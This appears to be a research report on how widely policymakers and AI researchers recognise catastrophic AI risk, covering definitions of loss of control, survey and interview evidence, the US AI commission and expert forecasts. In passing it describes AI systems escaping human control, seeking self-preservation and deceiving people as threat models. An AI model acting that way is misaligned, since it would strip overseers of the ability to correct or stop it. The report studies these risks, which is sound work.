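# How widely decision makers recognise catastrophic AI risk, and how that recognition spreads

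## What recognition of catastrophic AI risk means and how it is measured

Recognition of catastrophic AI risk means that people with power over artificial intelligence (AI) accept that it could cause mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems such as electricity, finance or government. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, both raised the possibility of machines escaping human control long before modern AI existed. Governments took little part in the debate until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials now range from alarmed to completely unfamiliar with the risk, and nobody has a reliable count of how many fall into each group.

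The decision makers in this report are the people who build advanced AI, regulate it, legislate on it or run national security. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written in mid-2026, the head of the French think tank CeSIA guessed that about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy, with another 1,000 or so staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank analysts and leading journalists around them. These are a campaigner's rough figures, but it makes sense to count the larger group because a president's opinion on a technical subject depends a good deal on advisers, and a law depends on the office that enforces it.

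### The terms

The terms "catastrophic" and "existential" cause the most confusion because people often use them interchangeably. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguished them by how well states can cope. An emergency requires a local response and a disaster a regional one. A catastrophe requires all of a state's resources and at first overwhelms it. An existential event would overwhelm every state at once and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Existential risk is therefore the most extreme part of catastrophic risk. An official who finds extinction absurd can still be very worried about the less extreme part, which includes biological weapons made with AI's help, a financial collapse caused by automated trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons after a fault in a military command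 system.

Loss of control is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term for advanced AI systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, uses nearly the same definition and describes deep disagreement about how likely this is. Some people think extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the problem in time.

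Legislators have used "loss of control" far more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions of the term and found no shared meaning. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers, among other things, a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a customer-service chatbot that starts giving medical advice. Stix and colleagues propose three grades: "deviation" for harm that people can easily contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that they can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as extinction. When two senators say they fear loss of control, one may mean easily contained harm and the other extinction.

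The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe an AI's abilities, and neither implies harm. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult across cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call from October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

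### Degrees of recognition

A person can recognise catastrophic AI risk strongly in one respect and weakly in another. An invented example is Helen Marsh, deputy national security adviser of a mid-sized European country.

| Degree | What it takes | Where Marsh stands |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of the risk | Knowing that serious people expect AI could cause a catastrophe | Yes, since a briefing in 2023 |
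| Thinking it possible | Declining to rule it out | Yes |
| Giving it a probability | Putting a number on it | About 10% by 2050 |
| Ranking it | Setting it against other problems | Sixth, behind sabotage of undersea cables and the winter gas supply |
| Saying so in public | A speech, an interview, a signature | Never |
| Acting | Spending money, authority or favours on it | Once: she drafted a rule making AI companies report security breaches, to protect banks |

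Marsh, a security official, sees no contradiction in giving AI catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and ranking it only sixth. The cables are her job, while AI is the digital ministry's. She knows what to do about gas storage but has no idea what to do about superintelligence. Her only action relevant to AI risk had another motive. Researchers would call her alarmed if they saw only her estimate, and indifferent if they read only her speeches.

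The head of CeSIA uses a shorter scale with four levels: awareness (Level 0), conviction (Level 1), active engagement (Level 2), and championing the cause at some personal sacrifice (Level 3). It works well for planning a lobbying campaign, since a campaigner wants to know what to ask of someone next. As a measuring tool, it assumes that each level depends on the one below, and Marsh's banking rule shows how that assumption fails.

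### Powerful and dangerous

Someone can believe that AI will be very powerful without believing that it could be catastrophic. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report appeared in 2021, wrote that AI "will be the most powerful tool in generations for benefiting humanity". A reader can agree with that and conclude that the country should build AI faster.

The reasoning is that AI will determine which countries are rich and militarily strong, and that whoever builds it first will control it. On this view, rivals will not stop, so any delay gives them the advantage, and safety rules cause delay. The US senator Ted Cruz argued along these lines when he said regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation".

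Belief in loss of control undermines the second step, since a country that cannot control what it builds gains nothing by building it first, but it does not undermine the third. When an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Nate Soares, who quotes both politicians in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), found Vance's answer encouraging because Vance was engaging with the real problem. Some of Soares's friends took it as a sign that Vance would race regardless. The answer fits both readings, since an official can recognise the danger and still favour racing if she expects the other side to carry on.

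*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, sorts opinion into three camps: those who think AI is overhyped, those who expect superintelligence, and those who see a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades. The camps disagree even about a familiar threat such as AI-assisted hacking. People in the "normal" camp expect defences to spread in time, while those who expect superintelligence may want a wholly new kind of regulation. Asking officials how important AI will be is therefore a poor way to measure whether they recognise catastrophic risk, because those who want to race to build AI and those who want to ban it will both answer "very".

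### The evidence and how it misleads

Surveys can measure any degree of recognition short of action, because the researcher chooses the question, but that choice strongly affects the answer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. About 3% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk, well behind malicious use (11%) and misinformation (9%). The team concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. The question doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures only which worry researchers rank first. Marsh, with her 10%, would have fallen outside the 3%. The team also counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "advanced AI" (2.0%) separately. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, conceded in *Are AI researchers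 concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

Asking for a probability brings other problems. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such a question treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Respondents who have never thought about the matter can still give an estimate, which counts as much as any other in the average.

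People who disagree with a statement about AI risk may also be judging the risk's priority rather than whether it is possible. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. When researchers surveyed people about the statement, 31.2% disagreed with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed thought other problems were more important, while 23.4%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, said that AI would not cause extinction. Others may have thought the same without writing it down, but it would be a mistake to assume that all 31.2% did.

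It is hard to measure whether people have heard of a risk, because asking about it tells them about it. One way round this is to ask an open question and see who mentions AI unprompted. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a small test of this kind on 300 Americans, but says that some participants did not take the questions seriously and that the 24% means little by itself.

Survey results also depend on who answers. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey; the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. Self-selection can be much stronger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk on the subject at Harvard University where the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if AI development went ahead unimpeded,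 was 50% before the talk and 70% after it. The rise may be a real effect of the talk, but the starting figure mostly reflects who goes to such talks. A survey of officials that recruits through contacts and referrals (a convenience sample) has the same weakness.

Elite interviews, which are research interviews with people chosen for their office or influence, can reveal opinions that those people never express in public. Soares, who runs a research institute that has warned about AI for decades, offers an informal example. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were "much bigger than that". He feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, in a process that might start within three years. The story is weak evidence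 of how common such views are. Soares cannot share the details, and some of his critics suspect that politicians tell supporters what they want to hear. The head of CeSIA has a bleaker impression from international forums, where at least a third of the policymakers they met did not know that serious people were worried. That sample is also biased, but it probably overstates officials' awareness, since people who attend meetings on AI ought to know more about it than colleagues who don't.

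Researchers can avoid the problem of access by coding public statements, which means sorting or counting what people have said on the record. CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on governing AI, and found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The low counts for the last two terms don't show that almost nobody in the consultation recognised the risk, because a keyword search misses people who privately take catastrophe seriously but leave it out of their submissions. CeSIA saw this happen when about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, invited it to join a submission to an international consultation. The final text named no risk at all, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading.

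Counting the politicians who have mentioned extinction can also overstate recognition. The count would include Senator Cruz, who once asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Even Soares, who welcomed the question, found Cruz somewhat dismissive.

Signatures are public and easy to verify, and they record what people say should be a priority. They don't show how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is or what they would give up to prevent one. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, and their companies went on building more capable systems. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the person may disagree, may never have seen the text, or may work for a ministry that forbids signing such statements.

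Official documents are difficult to use as evidence of recognition because they have many authors. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. The declaration was not binding, and signing it shows only that each delegation was willing to accept the wording. Laws are binding and come closest to measuring action, but each sets its own threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, and legislators may vote for the same bill for unrelated reasons. A strict law can also go unenforced, as the head of CeSIA fears will happen with the European Union's AI Act.

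### Common knowledge

Private opinion and public speech can differ across a whole institution. Suppose Marsh sits on a committee with two colleagues who also each put the risk at 10%. Each of the three would raise it if she expected support, but she takes the others' silence for disbelief and says nothing. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) defines it as collectively underestimating the majority's view, and contrasts it with false consensus, in which people overestimate how many others think as they do.

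A confidential note could tell Marsh that her colleagues agree with her, but she would not know whether they knew her opinion, so she still could not count on them to back her up. If the chair read the note aloud, each would hear it and see the others hear it. Their agreement would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Public declarations can have the same effect. The Center for AI Safety gave the creation of common knowledge as one purpose of its 2023 statement, and the organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* used the same phrase two years later.

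The best evidence that political elites misjudge one another comes from climate policy. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) surveyed the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China about what they thought others believed. According to PoliSciData's summary, every group underestimated public support for climate policy, and correcting the error made people more willing to support such policy. Respondents also overestimated how far their own peers agreed with them, which complicates the story of the silent committee. If the same is true of beliefs about AI risk, a worried official may overestimate how many colleagues share her worry, and an unworried one may assume that everyone else is unworried too.

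For AI, the evidence of hidden agreement is mostly anecdotal. Soares reported in June 2025 that some members of Congress had privately praised his forthcoming book on extinction from AI, but that none would yet endorse it publicly. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks hidden agreement is the lesser problem. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most policymakers have never heard of AGI or extinction risk, so advocates who worry about respectability are solving the wrong problem. He has a reason to favour this view, since his group exists to brief lawmakers. Officials who have never heard of the risk need a briefing, while those who are hiding their opinion need to see others state theirs. A single event can partly meet both needs. In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*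 (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

To tell whether officials are unaware of catastrophic AI risk or are keeping their concern to themselves, researchers would first need to ask an open question to find out who already knew of the risk. They would then need to ask the same officials, in confidence, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how they think their colleagues would answer. If the officials' own estimates were well above the ones they attributed to each other, it would mean that they share a concern they are not voicing.

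## What officials thought before 2023

In late 2019 and 2020, two political scientists at the University of Warwick interviewed 16 people who help to govern emerging technologies (Nathan and Hyams, 2021, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*). The interviewees were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people with related roles in civil society and business. The researchers asked open questions and kept the interviewees anonymous, but their list of topics did not include how likely a catastrophe was or what colleagues believed. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how officials talked about catastrophic risk, but not of how many accepted it.

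### The interviews

Every interviewee's job covered AI or biotechnology, though some did not work directly on catastrophic threats. Nathan and Hyams recruited a convenience sample through trusted contacts, relevant organisations and referrals, which gave them access to some very senior people. The sample probably leans towards people who already took catastrophic risks seriously. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing governance dealt with them, and the obstacles to improving it. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, revised the labels as they read, and grouped them into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

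The interviewees doubted that governments were ready, though they did not dispute the risk. When pressed on what would happen if AI rapidly developed powerful and malign abilities, one person who had written AI policy said, "I'm not sure…what the response would be". Several people expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 arrived, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its security only after 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. Early in the Covid crisis, an official in UK research policy answered a question about future technology by talking about Covid and the value of small, flexible teams with a direct link to central government. Nathan and Hyams call this a "problem-solving mindset", in which officials move quickly from discussing a possible threat to discussing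 what they can achieve by extending existing practice. Officials who think this way are likely to stop discussing a threat that nobody yet knows how to fix.

Under realism, the interviewees explained why so few institutions worked on catastrophic risks, mostly by pointing to jobs and budgets. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to mandates from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies competing for the same money, and so have no incentive to look at risk. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as unpredictable. A former government researcher put more weight on overwork, comparing legislators to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about the next thing. Others blamed rivalry between states, or turf battles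 that wreck even well-designed new systems.

Most of the interviewees still thought that a well-placed person could make a difference, often by choosing the right words. One had persuaded a senior congressional aide that part of the problem deserved more attention. The aide's boss did not care about or understand the issue, but the interviewee and the aide changed a small piece of wording in a directive, which committed a significant sum to ethics research. A survey of members of Congress would have missed the aide, who was the only person in that office who recognised the risk.

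The terms used to describe the risk could also put people off. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like what risk managers already do. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years people could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Several interviewees thought that speeches and articles by eminent figures helped, and Nathan and Hyams give Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay on AI in The Atlantic as an example.

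Governance outside government was the most hopeful theme. One interviewee thought that companies, development banks, insurers and pension funds made the real decisions. The head of a non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for working with policymakers, since profit and tenure give them little incentive to work on biosafety policy. But the director of another pointed out that if one country imposes safeguards, businesses may move to a country without them. The scientists may also need persuading. Hyams (2022) interviewed leading AI and biotechnology researchers for *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy* and found that many prized interesting research for its own sake.

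None of the officials Nathan and Hyams quote called an AI catastrophe impossible. They compare the situation to climate policy, where senior decision makers accept the science but still do not act decisively. The comparison overstates how widely officials accepted the risk from AI, because people who raised the subject with a less carefully chosen audience met open disbelief.

### Three early warnings

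Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, warned about superintelligence long before most of his colleagues had heard of it. He drew on an April 2003 hearing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the House Science Committee's record of the hearing, lists the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil among the witnesses. By Sherman's account, the experts agreed that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. That November, almost two decades before ChatGPT, the U.S. Congress passed a nanotechnology research law that included "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns for the research programme to consider.

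Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, told a healthcare technology conference that creating intelligence beyond the human level was "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". (He revised the text in 2013, so some of the wording may be later.) He argued that intelligent computers would help to build still more intelligent ones, and that keeping such a machine in a box would not work because somebody would give it access to the world in return for a stock tip. He took some comfort from the thought that intelligence does not imply ambition, by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world. His washing machine, unlike his pet mouse, did not seem to care whether he turned it off. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers without self-awareness, or at least without ambition.

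Sherman also feared that society would waste the decades it would have to prepare for AI. By contrast, the world had six years to prepare for the atomic bomb after Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939.

When Representative Brad Sherman asked the House Science Committee for further discussion and perhaps a report, the political humour site Wonkette covered the request in *Brad Sherman*, subtitled "Protecting Your Family From the Robot Menace". It joked that if he wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress. In June 2008 he chaired a hearing at which, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, panellists called for an international consensus on research that might lead to superintelligence, but the main subject was genetic enhancement. In May 2019 he submitted a statement to the science committee (Sherman 2019,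 *Engineered Intelligence*) that opened with the same words as his old speech. His timescale may have hurt his case, because House members face re-election every two years and the danger he described was 25 years away.

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a conference of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and recommended government oversight. *Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?*, a reply published on the national security website The Cipher Brief, rejected the idea on two grounds. The commentator, who admitted to being no expert in AI, argued first that machines with human-like consciousness were so far off that they might never arrive. The second argument, which does not depend on the first, was that the United States was already in an arms race with Russia and China, and that inspectors could monitor missiles but not a small team writing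 code. The commentator concluded that government laboratories and defence companies had to work "without interference" while the debate went on.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the General Assembly a milder warning in the same year. In *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a 2026 UN News article, Johnson recalls that Guterres praised AI's "spectacular" potential and warned of its effect on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". This is a concern about upheaval, which need not include mass deaths or loss of control. The next step in the article's timeline of UN action came six years later, in 2023, when his advisory body on AI appealed for global governance.

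### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

By then US officials were also hearing powerful AI described as a race with China. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

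A defence bill set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021), and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. NSCAI's *The Final Report* includes its mandate, which was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence.

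The commission both learned from officials and taught them. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes two years of classified and unclassified briefings and meetings with hundreds of people from government, business, universities and civil society. He wrote that nearly all of them agreed AI was enormously powerful, the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and democratic principles should guide its use. He mentioned concerns only in general terms, noting that AI "like any technology" could create new problems.

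The commissioners had good opportunities to hear about catastrophic risk. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, sent them a joint comment with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and another group that studies catastrophic risk. One of the 15 commissioners, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford.

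Competition with China nevertheless dominated the final report of March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win" this competition. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and they called a proposed $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment". Eight of the report's 16 chapters come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition".

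The chairs' letter warns about people using AI, such as hostile states spreading disinformation or terrorists turning commercial drones into weapons, and proposes more AI as the defence. It does not mention loss of control. The full report, at more than 750 pages, discusses the subject briefly. It acknowledges that AGI could be dangerous and calls for research on value alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. It also states that only humans may authorise the launch of nuclear weapons, and proposes talks with China and Russia to prevent military systems that react at machine speed from escalating a conflict when nobody wants it. A chapter on "justified confidence" covers testing and reliability. The commissioners had evidently heard of loss of control and thought it possible, but they ranked it far below losing to China.

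The press paid little attention. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* observed that senior policymakers of both parties admired the commission's report because it reinforced what they already thought. In a report quoted in *AI race considerations in a report by the U.S. House Committee*, the House Armed Services Committee expected the winner of the AI race to gain a "perhaps insurmountable" military and economic advantage. *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021) describes an event at which two commissioners discussed an "existential" struggle with China for supremacy in AI. Four years earlier, Musk had used "existential" to describe the danger from AI itself.

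Transformer credits the NSCAI with a lasting influence on policy and appointments. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Matheny was among the officials behind the controls. How many people the commission persuaded is hard to judge, because so many of its readers already agreed with it. But it made its recommendations easy to act on by supplying draft laws and executive orders with them.

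### Disbelief and incentives

The interviews covered pandemics as well as AI, so they offer a rough way to separate the effects of disbelief from those of bad incentives. No health official doubted that pandemics could happen, yet interviewees who worked on pandemics complained of unsteady funding, short political horizons and governments that would wait for a disaster before acting. Officials who accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe would have faced the same obstacles, so persuading them would have solved only part of the problem.

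Disbelief was an extra obstacle for AI, but officials were more sceptical of some forecasts than others. Senior policymakers took seriously the idea that whichever country won the AI race would gain an insurmountable advantage, although this was also a speculative forecast about machines that did not exist. It fitted a rivalry they already worried about and gave the Pentagon and the chip industry reasons to ask for money, whereas Sherman's forecast gave nobody grounds to ask for a bigger budget. Many officials who objected that it was science fiction were probably sincere, but the objection was also easier to maintain when agreeing would have brought them only extra work and some ridicule.

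That ridicule makes the two kinds of obstacle hard to tell apart in any one person. The former civil servant who feared looking like a doomsday prepper had no doubts about the risk, and the obstacle was that the general probably wouldn't believe in it. Calling the subject "tail end risk mitigation" avoids the embarrassment, but it also hides the speaker's concern from colleagues who might share it.

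The lack of a responsible department was purely a problem of incentives, and perhaps the easiest one to fix. Sherman had to raise superintelligence in a science committee and in a subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. Nathan and Hyams think that catastrophic risks often drop off the agenda almost by accident, because officials are overstretched and nobody has the job of reminding them. A government can correct that by giving someone the job. Nathan and Hyams are less hopeful about elections and about economic and military competition, since reforms there threaten powerful people who have reasons to resist.

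## What AI researchers and company staff report believing, 2016 to 2026

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series, so officials who took AI catastrophe for science fiction could have found the figure. How well it reflects researchers' beliefs depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

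### The surveys of AI authors

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject. In total, 2,778 researchers (15%) responded. In October 2025 the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that also covers the 2022 survey, which 738 researchers (17%) answered.

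Nearly all the 2023 respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that it would exist one day, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differed in the cause or period they specified.

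| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five adding up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

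These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people Grace asked about losing control gave higher estimates, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. The median doubled from 5% to 10% although the share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so this small shift was enough to double the median.

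The format of the answer also matters. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the worst one a mean of only 9%, even though they had assumed that very capable AI would exist, which should have raised their estimates. Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the team asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the researchers' 5%, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%.

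Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, also give lower numbers than AI experts. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Some of the gap between that 3% and the surveys' 5% may come from the surveys' use of the word "disempowerment". AI Impacts concedes that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so a politician who quotes the survey as a 5% chance of extinction overstates the result.

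There is good evidence that the median of 5% did not arise because worried researchers were keener to take part. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, and those who had given it little or no thought also produced a median of 5%. The figure is much weaker evidence of conviction, because people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were performing "a careful risk analysis". Another researcher, Mitchell, ignored her invitation and suspected that such surveys attract junior people, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

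The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the AI authors' 16.2%.

ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. They did not become more worried, however. The share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean answer to the main extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Among researchers, as among officials, expecting powerful AI sooner is separate from expecting it to be catastrophic.

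The larger change was in the share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, which rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. But only about 35% of the 2023 respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

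Grace's team ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon", so the published extinction estimates date from October 2023. Members of a newer panel have rated AI's importance instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

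A forecast from the same panel shows how quickly such opinions become outdated. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Among the panel's experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts can be optimistic and still recognise catastrophic risk. In Grace's 2023 survey, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

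### Whether sceptics know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to test whether researchers disagree about the risk because many have never met the arguments for it. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of those who replied were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

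Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will all tend to protect themselves and seek some of the same things, because these help with almost any goal. Of those who replied, 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.)

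Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlation here was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Some of that may come from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and were by far the most worried group. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who start to worry about AI read about it. Respondents who didn't know the term may still have been familiar with the thought behind it, since 51% of all respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

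In a small experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. One was a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article that avoided the subject and served as a baseline. Respondents became very slightly more concerned, but he could not distinguish the change from chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading Russell's summary should have reduced it. The test was weak, though, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, got far enough to give their opinions again.

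Differences of judgement explain more. Only 27% of respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI too distant to be worth worrying about. One respondent objected that a forecast of rapid progress extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same reasoning would predict impossibly small transistors. More information about instrumental convergence would not answer that objection. Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may resist them. Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI sooner.

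The survey also shows how easily a single question can misrepresent people's views. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both and are hard to classify as either sceptics or believers. Nine out of ten people Field contacted did not reply, so self-selection could have affected all these percentages, but it would not easily explain why those who did reply disagreed with one another.

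### The Delphi study and the company heads

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 specialists. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), and rated 24 AI risks. Noetel (2026), a member of the team, lists dangerous capabilities first among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years, followed by competitive pressures.

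Loss of control has no single place in the ranking because the list splits it across more than one of its 24 entries. One entry, dangerous capabilities, covers things an AI system can do that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people or helping to develop weapons. Another covers AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Human criminals could also use dangerous capabilities, so an expert who rates that entry very highly may be thinking of terrorists rather than loss of control.

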